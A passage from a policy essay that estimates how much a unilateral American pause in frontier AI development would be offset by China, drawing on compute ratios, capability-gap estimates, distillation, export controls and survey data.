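| Lead at the start of a 12-month pause | Share lost if China's pace is unchanged | Pace at which China cancels the whole delay |
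|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 50% | 1.5 |
| 9 months | 25% | 1.75 |
| 12 months | None | 2 |

These figures measure only how long the pause delays the world's best system. An American official who cares more about which country is ahead would judge the same pause differently, because if China kept its pace, it would go from 6 months behind to 6 months ahead.

### The gap in models and computing power

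Benchmark scores suggest the two countries are almost level. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) reports that Stanford University found the top American model leading the top Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. On leaderboards where people choose between two models' answers, a 39-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's March figure was already lower.

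The formula needs a lead in months, so a percentage can't go into it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that China was 3 to 12 months behind, according to a translation of its report on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026). In November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at 6 to 9 months.

The gap may be smaller for some dangerous abilities. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in November that nobody should still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. In September, an American developer had reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. Zhipu's model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and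 remove its safeguards. The committee was arguing for measures against Chinese models, which gave it reason to stress how good they were. But if the comparison is right, a pause to contain this danger would have started with a lead of at most about five months.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, and Wang says roughly seven. Many companies share the American total, so a single American developer has a smaller advantage. Parrack puts a leading American lab at about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. If the two had equally good models, this might make the American lab's research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power.

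The same rule gives a rough estimate of what a partial slowdown would do. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power from improving models to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They estimate that capping the share used to improve models at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI-driven progress by about a year. In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing power to improve its models. Under the rule, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve the company's pace of progress.

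If all American companies ran at half speed for 12 months and China kept its pace, the two countries would end up level, 6 months beyond where the United States had started. If the American companies stopped completely, the world's best system would be at the same point after a year, but China would be 6 months ahead. A stop would still hold back the best system more during the year. After 6 months it wouldn't have improved at all, whereas at half speed it would have improved by 3 months' worth of progress.

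### What would change China's pace

China's government already supports its AI companies. The House committee lists state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Beijing could spend more if it saw an American pause as a chance to take the lead. But both countries have tended to feel more urgency after a rival's success. China published its national AI plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, beat the world's top Go player, who was Chinese. Chinese companies rushed to build chatbots after ChatGPT appeared, and many American politicians called for more speed after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. If countries spend because they fear falling behind, a pause by the leader should reduce their spending. But Chinese officials who share Ma's doubts about American sincerity would have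 no reason to change their plans.

More money would help only if it bought more chips. By the square-root rule, a Chinese developer would need about 2.25 times its present computing power to work 1.5 times as fast. China would struggle to produce or import that many more chips within a year, because export controls limit what it can buy and its own chip factories lag behind foreign ones.

China could speed up its research by pooling the computing power its companies already have. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced computing power at barely 1%, and described a scenario in which China gathers about 10% of the world total in one national project. Ten times the computing power would make research about three times as fast, far more than China would need to cancel the whole delay. This is probably the best argument for expecting a large offset.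 But companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance would have to give up chips they use to serve customers. Beijing could also order this whether or not the United States paused, and in the AI Futures Project's scenario it does so while American companies are racing ahead.

A pause could also make more chips available to China. If American companies bought fewer, Nvidia and other chipmakers would have more reason to lobby for permission to sell there. Similarly, when one country burns less oil, oil becomes cheaper for others, but the US government can refuse to allow chip sales to China. A slowdown that moved chips from research to serving customers would cause less of this problem, because American companies would still want the chips.

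China has plenty of electricity. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* (2026) lists energy infrastructure among China's strengths, and in 2024 the country added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 50 in the United States. This lets Chinese companies run less efficient domestic chips in larger numbers. But China is short of chips, and an American pause wouldn't increase its generating capacity.

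Wang writes that American labs attract many Chinese researchers with higher pay and access to far more computing power. If a pause left them with no models to train, some might go home. They would have fewer chips there, so they would speed up China's research less than you would expect from their number. A slowdown that expanded safety research would also give many of them a reason to stay.

Customers could switch more easily. The House committee found that many American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. If American models stopped improving, more businesses would switch once Chinese models overtook them. Chinese developers would not earn money from every new user, because anyone can download these models and many users pay nothing. But newer licences require some large commercial users to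 negotiate terms, so the income could grow.

### Learning from the leader

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models in this way. The essay *America First* points out that if Chinese companies depend on American models to advance, they won't necessarily take over when those models stop improving.

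American companies have an interest in saying that rivals copy them, and Chinese developers have made discoveries of their own. DeepSeek, for instance, published efficient training methods that anyone could adopt. Still, American developers have far more computing power than Chinese developers but haven't pulled far ahead, which suggests that following is easier than leading.

A pause wouldn't remove this advantage immediately, because Chinese developers could keep learning from the best American models until they caught up. Suppose this takes six months, as in the example. They would then have to lead, and by Parrack's estimate they would advance at only about half their old pace (1 ÷ 1.9). Over the next six months, the world's best system would improve by about three months' worth of progress. The pause would therefore lose about a quarter of its delay, the same as if China had worked at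 three quarters of its old pace all year.

American companies that then resumed at their old pace would retake the lead in about seven months. Brose's claim that a lost lead can't be recovered would be right only if being ahead sped up research more than extra chips do. That hasn't been true so far, since China has come close to the American frontier from well behind. It could become true if AI takes over most research and each new model greatly speeds up work on the next.

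Theft would make the pause less effective. If Chinese spies copied the best American model on the first day, China would start the pause level with the United States. Even at about half the old pace, it could then make about six months of progress during the year, and just over half of the delay would be lost. Parrack argues that slowing down would give American companies time to protect their models against theft, and that their lead isn't reliable until they do.

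Together, these channels make it more likely that China's pace would fall somewhat than that it would rise to one and a half times the old one. Limited chips and the loss of a leader to copy would hold China back, and the movement of researchers and customers looks too small to make up for them. The main exception is a national project that pools China's chips, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say with much confidence how likely that is.

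### How China responded to chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. In response, Huawei expanded production of its own AI chips. DeepSeek trained the model it released in December 2024 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, weaker chips designed to comply with the first version of the controls, and found ways to get more out of each one. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was the embargo on chips, not a lack of money.

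The controls didn't cause all of this. China set up its first large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the controls, and American companies also work hard on efficiency.

It is also unclear how much of the controls' effect China has offset, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be today if Chinese companies had been free to buy any chip they wanted. CNAS (2025) predicted in July 2025 that the gap in capabilities should widen as the controls took hold. That December, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control (Chhabra, 2025). But in March 2026, Stanford found the top models nearly level. The effect may have been slow to appear. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could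 fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Even with a precise answer, we would not know how China would respond to a pause. Export controls deprive Chinese companies of chips they need while their rivals keep advancing, so the companies must find a substitute or fall further behind. If a rival paused instead, Chinese companies would keep their chips and could catch up without extra effort. The controls are therefore better evidence of China's ability to speed up than of its willingness to do so once its rival has stopped.

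In July 2025 the US government said it would again allow Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip it had blocked in April. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were urging companies not to buy it. Beijing kept trying to replace American chips even after the United States eased this restriction, perhaps because it expected the permission not to last. It might also assume that an American pause could end at any time, and carry on as planned.

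A real slowdown might also come with new controls. According to Qi, Amodei's September proposal combined slower development with tighter limits on chip exports and action against distillation. If China then spent more on AI, observers might attribute the increase to the slowdown when China was in fact reacting to the controls. The combination could also make the slowdown itself look hostile, as it did to the experts Qi quoted.

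### Public support for pausing alone

In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. But the question didn't mention China, so the results don't show how many people would still support a slowdown if China kept going.

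The climate surveys conflict on whether support for a policy depends on other countries joining. Support for an AI pause may depend on it more, because a country that pauses alone might fear that another will gain a military advantage, which isn't usually a concern for a country that cuts its emissions alone.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most people who discuss a pause in AI development want a mutual one. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which is primarily asking for a treaty that China would also sign. The post estimates that the safety rules people are proposing in the meantime would affect the race by only about 1 to 2%.

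A survey experiment could measure support for pausing alone. Researchers could tell one random group of respondents that China had agreed to pause, another that it would continue at its present pace, and a third that it would speed up. The drop in support from the first group to the second would show how much people dislike pausing alone, and any further drop in the third would show how much a Chinese reaction matters to them. The questions would need careful wording, because people told that China would overtake the United States may answer differently from people told that the pause would still delay the most dangerous systems by six months, even though both statements describe the same outcome in the example.
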